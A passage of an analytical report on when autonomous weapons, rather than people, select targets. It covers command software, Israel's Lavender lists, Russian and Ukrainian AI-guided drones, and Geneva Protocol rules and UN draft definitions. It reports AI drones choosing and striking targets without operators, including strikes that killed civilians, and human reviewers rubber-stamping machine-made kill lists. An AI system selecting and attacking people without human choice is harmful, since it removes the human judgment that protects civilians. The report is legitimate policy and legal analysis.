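This is a poor reason for the label, because every autonomous weapon follows rules that people wrote, including LOCAAS with its library of target signatures. A rule such as "attack a radar before a jammer" only ranks classes of target, which isn't enough under the directive. The label was right if planners had loaded a list of particular targets for the bombs to divide up, but not if the bombs were free to attack whichever detected object ranked highest.

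The test reports don't settle this. The word "pop-up" suggests that the bombs had no entry for that target before they detected it, but the laboratory didn't say whether they struck it. The update in the last test is easier to classify. If a person at the ground station chose the new target, that counts as human selection, and the bombs only worked out which of them should attack it. If another program chose it, software still selected the target, but on the ground instead of in the air.

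The Air Force didn't plan to field the technology on this bomb. After the second test, it canceled planned flights with decoys and shifted work to a simulation environment called the Colosseum. Tests of twelve bombs on ranges show that weapons can divide targets among themselves in flight, but not how they would do so with civilian traffic nearby.

### Command software and the CSIS proposal

The software that assigns weapons can run outside them. In the late 1950s, the US began to use a computer network called SAGE to defend North America against bombers. According to CNAS, SAGE combined radar reports, tracked aircraft and showed operators which defenses were in range. The operators then ordered the attack. Later versions could send updates to the interceptors without a person relaying them.

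Today's command software does this with many more sensors and weapons. The US Army launched its Next Generation Command and Control program in July 2025, with separate industry teams led by Lockheed Martin and Anduril. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven Smart System, which analyzes intelligence and helps staff find targets, a formal program of record and in effect the main part of its plan to connect the military services. Drone makers also have their own software. According to Just Security, Anduril has described its Lattice software as letting a single operator command a team of drones, and that operator can hardly choose a target for each drone by hand.

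These systems don't yet work together well. In May 2026 the Army held an event at Fort Carson, Colorado, to get products from different companies to exchange data. CSIS notes that Maven was built for intelligence and targeting, not to direct thousands of drones in real time. There are no public figures on how often these systems recommend the wrong target or how often operators reject their recommendations.

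CSIS argued in July 2026 that the US should count such software as a weapon system in its own right. Bondar and Mande reason that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, and that command software can already select and engage targets in that sense, or will soon do so without an operator. They say people overlook this because they think of a weapon as something that flies. Their proposed definition covers any "agent" with this ability, whether it is built into a munition or is the software that commands one.

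The current approach has a gap when software outside the weapon chooses the target. Suppose command software picks a target and sends its coordinates to a drone that can only fly to coordinates. Someone who examined the drone alone would find nothing autonomous about it, and would have to examine the whole chain to see that no person had chosen the target.

The Pentagon may not need a new definition to close the gap. CNAS quotes the Pentagon's dictionary, which defines a weapon system as one or more weapons and all related equipment, personnel and services. Command software that sends weapons to their targets is arguably related equipment already, and a clear statement that it is might be enough.

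Bondar and Mande also write that their proposed directive would cover "any agent operating inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill." Read literally, this includes a program that translates intercepted messages, even though it selects no targets. Their formal definition is narrower and better because it requires the software to be able to select and engage targets.

Bondar and Mande want the US to adopt this software faster and warn that waiting has risks too. But under their definition, some of it would need senior review, and a new approval whenever its algorithms changed substantially. Companies update command software far more often than missiles. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). CSIS had considered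 such a command a possible place for the software.

If an operator has approved three vehicles and the software sends drones at only two of them, it has only prioritized among selected targets, so it would be semi-autonomous under the CSIS definition too. A Just Security article describes a harder case, in which AI agents propose whole courses of action to a commander and then carry out the steps. The commander might approve "destroy the enemy's air defenses tonight" along with a plan that lists 40 targets. Whether the commander has then selected those 40 targets depends on how carefully anyone looked at the list.

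### Approving a list that software has made

The best-known dispute about approving machine-made lists concerns Israel's war in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the report, the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. At one point as many as 37,000 people were on its list. The intelligence officers quoted in the report said the army knew the system was only about 90% accurate.

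According to a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the software had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the person was male.

In its reply to the Guardian, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives who may be attacked. Under its rules, analysts must examine each target independently, and each strike needs its own assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

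Outsiders can't fully resolve the disagreement. The sources were anonymous, and Fortune couldn't verify their accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. Human Rights Watch (2024) was more critical, warning that the military's digital tools in Gaza appeared to rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. The military's account and the sources' accounts don't contradict each other on every point, since an army can require an independent examination even if some of its officers spend 20 seconds on it.

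The officers describe two practices that raise different problems. In one, an officer looks at a single name for 20 seconds and authorizes a strike. The officer is badly informed but has still chosen a particular person, just as a pilot who fires at a distant aircraft based on a few radar readings has chosen that aircraft.

In the other, the army approves the list as a whole. A list has fixed members, so in that respect it looks more like a specific target group than a class. But if the approving officer knows only that the people on it scored above some threshold, the officer has in effect approved a description, "anyone with a high enough score," and the software has identified who fits it. The officer hasn't chosen each person, even though the list names them all. Lowering the threshold would add thousands of names that nobody had considered.

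The 20-second check can turn into the same thing. If an officer approves every name that belongs to a man, the officer only removes the women, and the software has chosen everyone else. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If 90% accuracy means that one marked person in ten wasn't a militant, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and checking their sex would not have removed any of the men among them.

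A longer check was feasible. Spending twenty minutes on each name would have taken about 12,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for six people. Twenty minutes still isn't much time to review the intelligence on a person's life, and officers may have felt that they couldn't wait.

Approval of a long list of targets can still count as human selection. A NATO commander may approve many targets at a single meeting, but staff and lawyers have already examined each one, and the commander can reject a target or suspend it until there is better intelligence. People have selected each target, although no single person did all the work. If nobody had examined the list, the commander's approval would be much weaker evidence of human selection.

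How often reviewers refuse targets is useful evidence of whether they are selecting them. If a tenth of the entries on a list are wrong, a random batch of 50 has only about a 0.5% chance of containing no mistakes, so an officer who approves all 50 has almost certainly approved at least one mistake. To show that its people select targets, a military could publish its refusal rates, or put known mistakes on the list and count how many the reviewers catch.

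Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombing the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. Whether or not that is a fair account of the war, machine-made lists do make such an appearance easy to produce, because each strike has a name, a score and an approval. This also matters for weapon-target assignment, because the argument that the software isn't selecting targets relies on a person having approved every vehicle it could attack. If another program wrote the list and nobody looked at the entries, that argument fails, and no person has chosen the targets at either stage.

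## Drones in the Russia-Ukraine war

Most attack drones need a radio link to an operator, and both Russia and Ukraine jam these links. Each has responded by having drones do part of the operator's work. The operator may still mark a particular truck on a screen, or may specify only a type of vehicle and a stretch of road. Some drones can be used in either way.

### The last few hundred meters

The Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone built from foam and plywood, uses a simple form of AI guidance. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the operator finds an object in the drone's video and locks onto it. The onboard computer then follows that object by its contrast and motion and corrects the flight path. If the link fails, the drone continues the attack. The computer doesn't classify the object, so it cannot distinguish a tank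 from a tractor.

An operator who sees an object and marks it moments before the drone takes over has selected the target about as clearly as anyone can with a guided weapon, whereas someone who fires a lock-on-after-launch missile may never see the target.

Ukrainian drones do much the same over similar distances. Litnarovych, citing the British military broadcaster Forces News in May 2026, wrote that AI guides them for the final several hundred meters. Michael Horowitz told ChinaTalk that some Ukrainian weapons can cover the last kilometer on their own, perhaps with a library of permitted targets. One guidance module, the TFL-1, costs $50 to $100, and about 20 brigades use it, according to RBC-Ukraine. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for small quadcopters and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

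The most cited hit rates come from research by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that drones with AI guidance for their final approach were three or four times as likely to hit their targets as remote-controlled ones. If so, remote-controlled drones usually missed, since quadrupling any hit rate above 25% would give more than 100%. Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have this guidance, up from 0.5%.

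There is less evidence for 2026. The success rate quoted for the TFL-1 early in the year was up to four times that of manual control. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, cites 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles by mid-range drones in May, but the hit rate can't be calculated without the number of drones launched.

A Ukrainian drone operator named Bohdan, quoted by Euromaidan Press, called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that performs badly against vehicles driving over uneven ground. The average hit rate can be high despite this problem if many of the targets are parked.

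### When the tracker follows the wrong truck

A tracker that relies on contrast and motion can switch from one object to another. Suppose two similar trucks, each ten meters long and traveling at 15 meters per second, pass each other in opposite directions. Seen from the side, they overlap for about two-thirds of a second, and when they separate the tracker may be following the wrong one. No public figures show how often this happens.

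The operator can see and correct the mistake only if the link still works. A drone flying at 25 meters per second covers the last 500 meters in 20 seconds and hits whatever the tracker is following at the end of that time. No person selected the second truck, but under the US directive the drone would still be semi-autonomous, because its users intended it to engage only the truck the operator had marked.

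Hit rates may overstate how often drones with automatic tracking hit the target their operator chose. A remote-controlled drone that loses its link will often hit nothing, but a drone whose tracker has jumped to another object may still hit a vehicle. Someone has to compare the wreck with the operator's video to know whether that vehicle was the chosen target.

Software that recognizes kinds of vehicles could stop the tracker from drifting onto a bush, though it wouldn't help with two army trucks of the same model. If the marked truck disappears behind a barn, a simple tracker has nothing left to follow, but a drone that can recognize trucks could look for another one. If its settings allow it to attack that second truck, the order has changed from "that truck" to "any truck in view." The Pentagon's 2012 rule on drones that lose contact would have prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon from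 attacking the second truck.

The TFL-1 has three modes, which RBC-Ukraine describes as green for manual tracking, red for AI targeting and blue for a neural network specialized in armored targets. In green mode, the operator clearly selects the target. Whether the operator also does so in the other two modes depends on whether the drone must wait for the operator to confirm what its software has found.

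A soldier quoted in Мартищенко's Radio Svoboda report, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, said the operator might not even see a target that the AI has already spotted from a kilometer away and marked with a square. An operator who approves that square has still chosen a particular object, but relies on the AI to identify it.

### What people chose in Operation Spiderweb

On June 1, 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) attacked Russian air bases as far away as Siberia with small drones. It had hidden the drones in wooden cabins on trucks parked near the bases, and opened the roofs by remote control. The SSU says it hit 41 aircraft. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), which compares video of the attack with satellite images, lists 12 as destroyed, two as damaged and eight as possibly damaged.

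There is good evidence that people chose individual aircraft. In SSU's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*, the agency's head says that its best drone operators gathered at a control point to carry out the attack. They controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks and watched live video, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. Janes thinks the drones probably flew to preset waypoints on autopilot before the operators took manual control. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that planners had marked weak points on the aircraft, such as fuel tanks and wing roots, and that the operators steered toward them.

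It is less clear what the software did when a link failed. According to the SSU's *Security Service of Ukraine 2024* (2025), some drones lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route. In a statement quoted by Janes, the SSU said that the warhead went off automatically once the drone had reached a "specifically designated target." That wording suggests that a person had already chosen the target aircraft. Following a route to a chosen point requires only an ordinary autopilot, which the drones had in the open-source program ArduPilot.

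A stronger claim is that the drones could recognize bombers. Euromaidan Press' *At least 150 AI-guided Ukrainian drones strike 41 Russian aircraft* cites the outlet Clash Report, which wrote that Ukrainian military intelligence had scanned Russian bombers and trained an AI to recognize and dive at them. Military intelligence is a separate agency from the SSU, which ran the operation. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) mentions reports that the training images came from aircraft in Ukrainian museums and that Ukraine used the resulting algorithms for at least some of the attack.

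CSIS says such software likely helped operators find the weak points, but notes that nobody has publicly confirmed any autonomous AI strikes. CEPA found no direct evidence that machine vision guided the drones at the end of their flights. Just Security writes that the drones could identify and prioritize targets with onboard vision, but that operators selected the final target groups by hand.

According to the best-supported account, people picked the aircraft, while software kept the drones flying and may have helped with aiming. Even if software chose where on a bomber to strike, such as the wing root or the tail, the operator still selected the target by choosing that bomber.

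### Bombers on an airfield as a specific target group

Even if some of the drones found bombers by themselves after losing contact, people would still have selected the targets under the US directive, provided they had chosen a specific target group. "The bombers parked on this airfield" could be such a group. The aircraft are large, few and easy to count on a satellite image, and they are less likely than a tank formation to scatter before the drones arrive.

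But bombers move between bases. At Olenegorsk, in the Arctic, Janes identified Tu-95 bombers that belonged to a regiment from another base. The SSU spent more than 18 months preparing the operation. An order at the start of that period to attack "the bombers at Olenegorsk" would have specified a class of target within an area, because it would have covered whichever bombers were there on the day of the attack. An order given after someone had checked a recent image could instead mean the particular bombers in the image.

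Launching from nearby helps preserve that choice. If a truck is parked five kilometers from the runway and its drones fly at 20 meters per second, they arrive in about four minutes, which leaves little time for another bomber to land. A drone flying to the same base from Ukraine, about 1,900 kilometers away, would need more than 26 hours at that speed.

"The bombers parked on this airfield" is therefore a specific target group if it refers to aircraft that someone has recently located and the attack comes before others can replace them, but not if it means any bomber the drones find there.

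The group also doesn't include everything on the airfield. Janes lists an An-12 transport aircraft among those destroyed at Olenegorsk. An operator may well have chosen it, but if software had instead mistaken it for a Tu-95, which also has four propeller engines, the drone would have hit an aircraft outside the group.

### The evidence on Russia's V2U

The V2U is a Russian propeller drone with a warhead of about three kilograms. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that the drone's key feature is the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence." Its first known combat use was in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian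 radio specialist who has examined recovered V2Us, estimated that Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day by mid-May.

Accounts differ on what people tell the V2U to look for. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* says it looks for matches to stored images of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defenses. CSIS's study of Russian drones reports that it runs YOLOv5, a common object-detection program, and can recognize vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. The first list consists of classes of military targets, while the second would cover much of what goes on in an ordinary village. If Ukrainian intelligence is right about how the drone works, a person would not have chosen the individual target in either case.

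The best-known example is an attack on the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle and then dived at them. Long War Journal suggests that the software may have failed to tell civilian targets from military ones, or that developers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers often use them.

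Another possibility is that people were steering the drones. Long War Journal notes that an operator can fly a V2U by hand over the mobile phone network. CSIS reports that drones recovered in June and July 2025 still had the modems needed for this, while those recovered in October and November did not. Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* cites Beskrestnov as saying that Ukrainians had found at least three without a modem. So the drones at Velykyi Burluk, the most famous case of V2Us choosing their own targets, probably had a link. The best evidence that nobody was controlling V2Us comes from later drones.

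An operator cannot redirect a V2U that has no modem or call it off, but someone could still have chosen its target before launch, such as a building in a satellite image. If a V2U without a modem hit a vehicle that arrived after launch, that would be better evidence that no person chose the specific target. The V2U can probably do this because it has object-detection software, though Calibre Defence points out that such software works only if its developers have trained it well.

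### Whether any drone does the whole task alone

Experts disagree about whether either side has fielded a drone that finds, selects and attacks a target by itself. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, found that the AI systems Ukraine was using typically did not do this. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) wrote that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. CSIS's 2026 study of Russia concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system, the V2U.

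Bondar and Mande's CSIS paper on defining autonomy says that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest. But a few pages later, it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

Part of the disagreement is about which standard a drone must meet. Bondar and Mande require it to take a goal, plan its own route, find the target and work out how to attack it. The US definition requires much less. An old Harpy, which circles until it detects a radar, meets the US definition, and a V2U could too, though it falls well short of Bondar and Mande's standard.

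Ukraine may have used such drones before Russia did. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut roughly two years before. The drones entered a designated area, lost contact with their operator, then searched for targets and attacked them. Destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers were found there afterward. No operator could have watched the drones choose targets after contact was lost, so the account depends on the developer's word and the equipment and bodies found in the area. *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026) reports that the drones may have killed people, though its headline states this as fact. Ukraine has not widely adopted the method.

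On July 6, 2026, a drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Dubow (2026), in the opinion article *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, says that the drone had no connection to its operator and determined its targets on its own. LB.ua's explainer on AI guidance, *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), links a Molniya drone to Zaporizhzhia, which may be the same one. If so, the Molniya, known for following an object that its operator has marked, now also has a version that doesn't need an operator to mark the target.

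In November, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* treated it as established that Russian weapons can lock on automatically and continue guidance after losing their link. It attributed to Ukrainian intelligence the claim that some drones and cruise missiles can search for and choose their own targets.

### Hunting mode on a supply road

In an interview for TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer in Ukraine's Azov corps gives the clearest account of drones that receive a target class and a search area. In 2026 the corps began attacking Russian supply traffic with modified Hornet and Darts drones, which can now reach 250 kilometers. Commanders divide a road into sections and assign one to each unit. Intelligence officers set priorities, such as a type of vehicle carrying a type of cargo.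 The unit then sends its drones over the road "in hunting mode."

The officer says that the AI can recognize a type of target and attack it without the operator. Under the corps' policy, however, the operator makes the final decision. A drone can therefore launch with an order that specifies only a type of target and an area, and a person can still choose the individual truck before the attack.

With the same Hornet, the operator's order could take at least four forms:

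| Order and setting | What a person has specified by the time of the attack | Category under the US definitions |
|---|---|---|
| The operator marks a truck and the drone finishes the attack | One truck | Semi-autonomous |
| The drone searches the road and the operator approves each attack | One truck, which the software found | Semi-autonomous |
| The drone attacks a convoy of five fuel trucks that another drone is following | A specific target group | Semi-autonomous |
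| The drone attacks any fuel truck on this section of road | A target class and a search area | Autonomous |

The Hornet has the same airframe, camera and warhead in every row. The second and fourth rows may differ by only a single setting, and a lost link could have the same effect if the drone is instructed to continue without approval. "Autonomous" therefore better describes a way of using the Hornet than the drone itself.

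The Azov officer says the whole process can happen without a person "if necessary." A US unit with that plan would need senior review of its drone, even if operators approved nearly every strike.

Militaries have practical reasons to drop the approval step. Bondar and Mande write that a strike with one small drone can require three to six people. The Azov officer values the AI partly because it lets a unit launch several drones at once. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's weapons industry, argues that an operator can step in if something goes wrong with one drone but not with a swarm. It adds that drones that truly cooperate are not yet widespread.

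Russian crews have started painting white stripes and swirls on their trucks, apparently to confuse the drones' software. This could work against a drone in the fourth row, which has to recognize a fuel truck by itself. The paint should matter much less in the first row, because an operator can still recognize a striped truck. The stripes might even help a tracker like the Molniya's, which follows contrast.

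Tests outside the war show the same mixture of settings. In January 2026 a small drone at a Swedish test range detected several objects, ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026). People had set the limits of the mission, and an operator had a working link and was ready to take over but never did. If the operator had been required to approve the vehicle first, the same flight would have counted as semi-autonomous.

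## What the law of war and treaty drafts ask a person to specify

Under US policy, a Hornet drone that attacks any fuel truck it finds on a stretch of road selects its own target, but that doesn't make the attack illegal. The main treaty rules on what armed forces may attack are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that covers wars between states. It doesn't mention autonomous weapons, but several of its rules depend on how precisely an attacker has specified what to attack.

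### The rules on specific targets

Attackers may aim only at enemy fighters and at military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature. A school might qualify by its use if troops have turned it into a barracks. Four rules build on this:

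- Article 51(4)(a) prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, such as firing rockets into a city because enemy troops are somewhere in it.
- Article 51(5)(a) prohibits bombarding several clearly separated military objectives as if they were one, when they are in a town or another place with a similar concentration of civilians.
- Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
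- Article 57(3) applies when an attacker can choose between objectives that offer a similar military advantage. The attacker must take the one that is likely to endanger civilians least.

A further rule, proportionality, prohibits attacks that are likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

Showing that a class of objects is military doesn't show that a particular object belongs to that class. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) gives the example of mobile rocket launchers. Everyone may agree that these are military objectives, but this doesn't establish whether a sensor has detected a launcher or a lorry.

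Pointing to a military area is also not enough. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the defense argued that attacks were lawful because of the zones where they took place. The appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected this argument and looked at who was targeted in each incident.

However, an area can itself be a military objective, and Britain and several other countries have formally declared that they read the protocol this way. An army that shells a mountain pass to close it is attacking a specific objective, even if nobody is there. A search area is different, because a person who sends a Harpy to look for radars doesn't want to destroy the land the radars stand on.

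### Which countries the rules bind

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye have not, although the US signed it in 1977. Some of its rules also bind states that haven't joined, as customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as legally required.

The US accepts as customary law that attackers must distinguish military objectives from civilians and must not cause disproportionate harm. Sari notes that the US law of war manual also instructs attackers to confirm that they are about to attack the intended person or object. But in 1991 the US told the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that Article 57(3), on choosing the least dangerous objective, was not customary law. The US later joined a 1996 protocol on mines and booby traps that contains almost the same words as the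 rule on separate objectives in a town, so it has accepted that rule at least for those weapons.

Countries also differ on how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Norway's manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty." The US requires an honest belief that rests on more than speculation. A weapon programmed to attack any object with a 60% chance of being a tank would meet Norway's standard but hardly the French one.

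### Four tanks in four streets

Suppose a surveillance drone has followed four enemy tanks from the same platoon into a town and is still watching them. Each is parked on a different street, all within a square 300 meters wide. The first two streets are empty. The third tank is outside an apartment building where people still live, and the fourth is next to a line of people at a bakery.

The commander first considers attacking "the group" by shelling the whole square, which covers 90,000 square meters. Four circles with a radius of 10 meters, one around each tank, would cover about 1,260 square meters, or 1.4% of the square. Nearly all the shells would land elsewhere, among the houses. Article 51(5)(a) prohibits this, however valuable destroying the four tanks would be.

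Yet the same four tanks could well be a specific target group under the US directive, because they are a particular platoon, the commander has counted them, and the drone can tell them apart from any other tanks. They would be the same kind of group if they were spread over the same distance in an empty desert, where the town rule wouldn't apply. So a specific target group is not always a single military objective.

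The commander could instead attack each tank separately with a small guided missile. Suppose planners expect these strikes to kill no civilians at the first two tanks, two at the third and twelve at the fourth. The commander can attack the first two immediately, think hard about the third, and leave the fourth until the bakery closes. An average of 3.5 expected deaths per tank would hide the difference between the tanks on empty streets and the one near the bakery.

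One order can cover all four tanks if the commander treats each as a separate objective. For example, a commander who has checked each street could send four drones at the same moment, one to each tank. Some countries also allow a commander to weigh civilian harm against the advantage of an attack as a whole. That affects the proportionality calculation, but the tanks remain separate objectives.

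The protocol doesn't define "clearly separated." During negotiations, the US delegation said the objectives must be a significant distance apart, at least far enough for an attacker to strike them separately. On that view, whether objectives are clearly separated depends partly on the available weapons. Two tanks 50 meters apart might have counted as one objective for an artillery crew in 1977, but a crew with guided drones can easily hit one without hitting the other.

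If the commander has only one missile, Article 57(3) may determine which tank to fire it at. If all four tanks have the same value and the missile is equally likely to destroy any of them, the weapon-target assignment formula scores them equally, and a program might pick the tank by the bakery. Under Article 57(3), the commander must choose one of the tanks in the empty streets. If the tank by the bakery were the platoon commander's and worth much more, the advantages would no longer be similar, and only the proportionality rule would protect the people in line.

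### A lawful attack and a human-selected target

Whether a person selected the target and whether the attack is lawful are separate questions, and all four combinations are possible.

| | A person selected the target (semi-autonomous) | The weapon selected the target (autonomous) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | An operator fires a missile at one identified tank in an empty field | A commander sends a weapon to find enemy warships in a stretch of sea where there are no other ships |
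| Unlawful | An operator fires a missile at a working hospital that has no military use | A commander sends a weapon to attack anything shaped like a truck in a busy town |

The operator in the lower left has specified the target as exactly as anyone can, but being specific does not make that target a military objective.

The upper right is more controversial. When the commander launches the weapon, nobody knows which warship it will hit, if any. If the launch is the attack, one could argue that the attack isn't directed at a specific military objective and so violates Article 51(4)(a). But if the attack begins when the weapon turns toward a particular ship, it has a specific objective. The second reading fits better with how armed forces already use such weapons, but it doesn't settle who checks the ship.

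### Verifying a target that nobody has seen

Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, divides the duty to verify into four parts. Someone has to gather information about the target, judge how reliable it is, decide whether the target legally counts as a military objective, and confirm that what is about to be hit is the target the information describes. Sari calls the last part individuation.

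Before launching a Harpy, people make the legal judgment that hostile air defense radars are military objectives, build the library of signals, and set how close a match must be. The weapon does much of the rest, including choosing which radar to hit. Sari concludes that the operator can't have fully verified the target at launch, because the duty to verify applies to a particular radar, which nobody has found yet.

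The machine's part in selecting the target is fairly small here because the signal it detects is also what makes the object a target. Sari contrasts this with a weapon modeled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that learns what a type of target looks like. Normally the pilot assigns a particular target to each bomb. In Sari's version, the bomb searches an area for air defense vehicles and artillery, ranks what it finds and attacks. It relies on shapes in a camera image that usually, but not always, indicate a military vehicle. The value of the legal decision that artillery is a proper target therefore depends on how reliably those shapes correspond to real artillery.

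The same difficulty affects proportionality. Sari argues that nobody can compare the expected civilian harm with the military advantage before knowing which object the weapon will attack and what is around it. In the town with four tanks, a drone ordered to attack "any tank" might identify all four correctly and still attack the one by the bakery. That tank would be a military objective, but the attack could still be unlawful if the expected civilian harm were excessive compared with the military advantage.

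A commander can partly avoid this by choosing an area where the answer is the same for every object the weapon could hit. If a stretch of sea contains only warships, with nothing civilian near them, the risk to civilians is about the same whichever ship the weapon hits. Sari is right that the commander hasn't verified a particular ship but has achieved much of what verification is for. This doesn't help with a ship that surrenders after launch, and it doesn't work in a town, where the risk changes from street to street.

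The ICRC takes a stricter view of timing. According to Sari, it holds that people must finish verifying targets before they launch an autonomous weapon, and that advance instructions alone are not a sufficient precaution. Together, these requirements would leave little room for weapons that search for targets that nobody has yet found.

### The Red Cross test applied to a missile and a search

In its 2021 position, the ICRC describes an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person activates it, starts or triggers a strike by itself when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile. The user therefore doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target and the precise time or place of the strike.

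This describes a Harpy well. If its search area is 100 kilometers from the launch point, a Harpy flying at 185 kilometers an hour arrives after about 32 minutes and can keep searching for more than two hours. The person who launched it knows which kinds of radar it may attack and roughly where, but not which radar it will hit or when.

It is harder to apply to a homing missile that locks on after launch. Suppose a crew fires one at a known ship 60 kilometers away, with the same speeds as in the earlier example. The missile arrives after 226 seconds if the ship sails straight toward it, and after 255 seconds if the ship sails straight away. The crew has chosen the ship and knows the time of impact to within about half a minute, but by then the ship could be up to about 3.8 kilometers from where it was at launch.

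The missile still reacts to a general profile and could find another ship. But the crew has decided most of what the Harpy's user leaves undecided, so it makes sense to count the missile's use as human selection, unlike the Harpy's. The ICRC doesn't say how much precision "precise" requires, so a missile with a longer flight and an older sighting could be classified either way.

The ICRC's test is more demanding than the US one because it also covers the time and place of the strike. Under the US directive, an operator who picks out one truck and sends a drone to follow it all day and strike once the road is clear has selected the target. But the operator doesn't know when or where the strike will happen, or who will be nearby.

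### The Dutch definition and its "predefined criteria"

The Netherlands has used a definition of autonomous weapons that explicitly allows targets to be described rather than individually specified. Two government advisory bodies proposed it in 2015, and the government adopted it. It covers a weapon that, after a human decides to deploy it, selects and engages targets matching "predefined criteria" without human intervention, in an attack that nobody can stop once it has begun.

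The Dutch advisers still considered such a weapon autonomous, but they accepted that people could keep meaningful control over it by setting the criteria and deciding when to use it. Their main reason was that selecting and hitting the target is only a small part of a much larger process. Before the launch, people choose what kinds of target to attack, pick a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. The advisers also argued that a commander who decides to deploy the weapon remains responsible for it, so there need not be a gap in accountability. They opposed a different, hypothetical kind of machine that people could no longer control at all.

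The argument about responsibility is convincing, since an army can always find out who ordered the launch. The argument about planning depends on how well the plan still fits the situation when the weapon strikes. Planners can estimate the danger from attacking a tank in a typical street, but not in a street where people have since lined up outside a bakery, and the tank would meet the criteria either way.

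The last part of the Dutch definition also makes it narrower than the US one. US policy counts a Patriot battery in automatic mode as autonomous, but the Dutch definition, read literally, excludes it because its crew can shut it down.

### The UN drafts from September 2025 to September 2026

A similar argument about criteria and particular targets recurred in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement.

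The drafts describe an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The disagreement was over how much a person could specify before a weapon no longer met that description. Two UN transcripts and Sari's history of the drafts show how the answer changed.

| Draft | Effect of what a person specifies |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Setting the targets, or the parameters of a target profile, doesn't exclude a weapon |
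| December 2025 | Setting the parameters of the targets doesn't exclude it |
| March 2026 | Choosing the specific target or targets does exclude it |
| June 2026 | Determining a set of potential targets or their characteristics doesn't exclude it, but determining "the specific target or group of targets" does |
| September 2026 | The group must be a "specific group of targets" |

The exclusion was added because some governments feared that the December text, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles that armed forces already use lawfully. It then caused a new dispute over where to put the word "specific." According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets," as the ICRC had suggested. Bangladesh argued that "specific group of targets" could let a weapon pick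 individual targets within a broader category, whereas "group of specific targets" would make clear that a person had determined each one. South Korea thought that "specific" before "targets" would be redundant.

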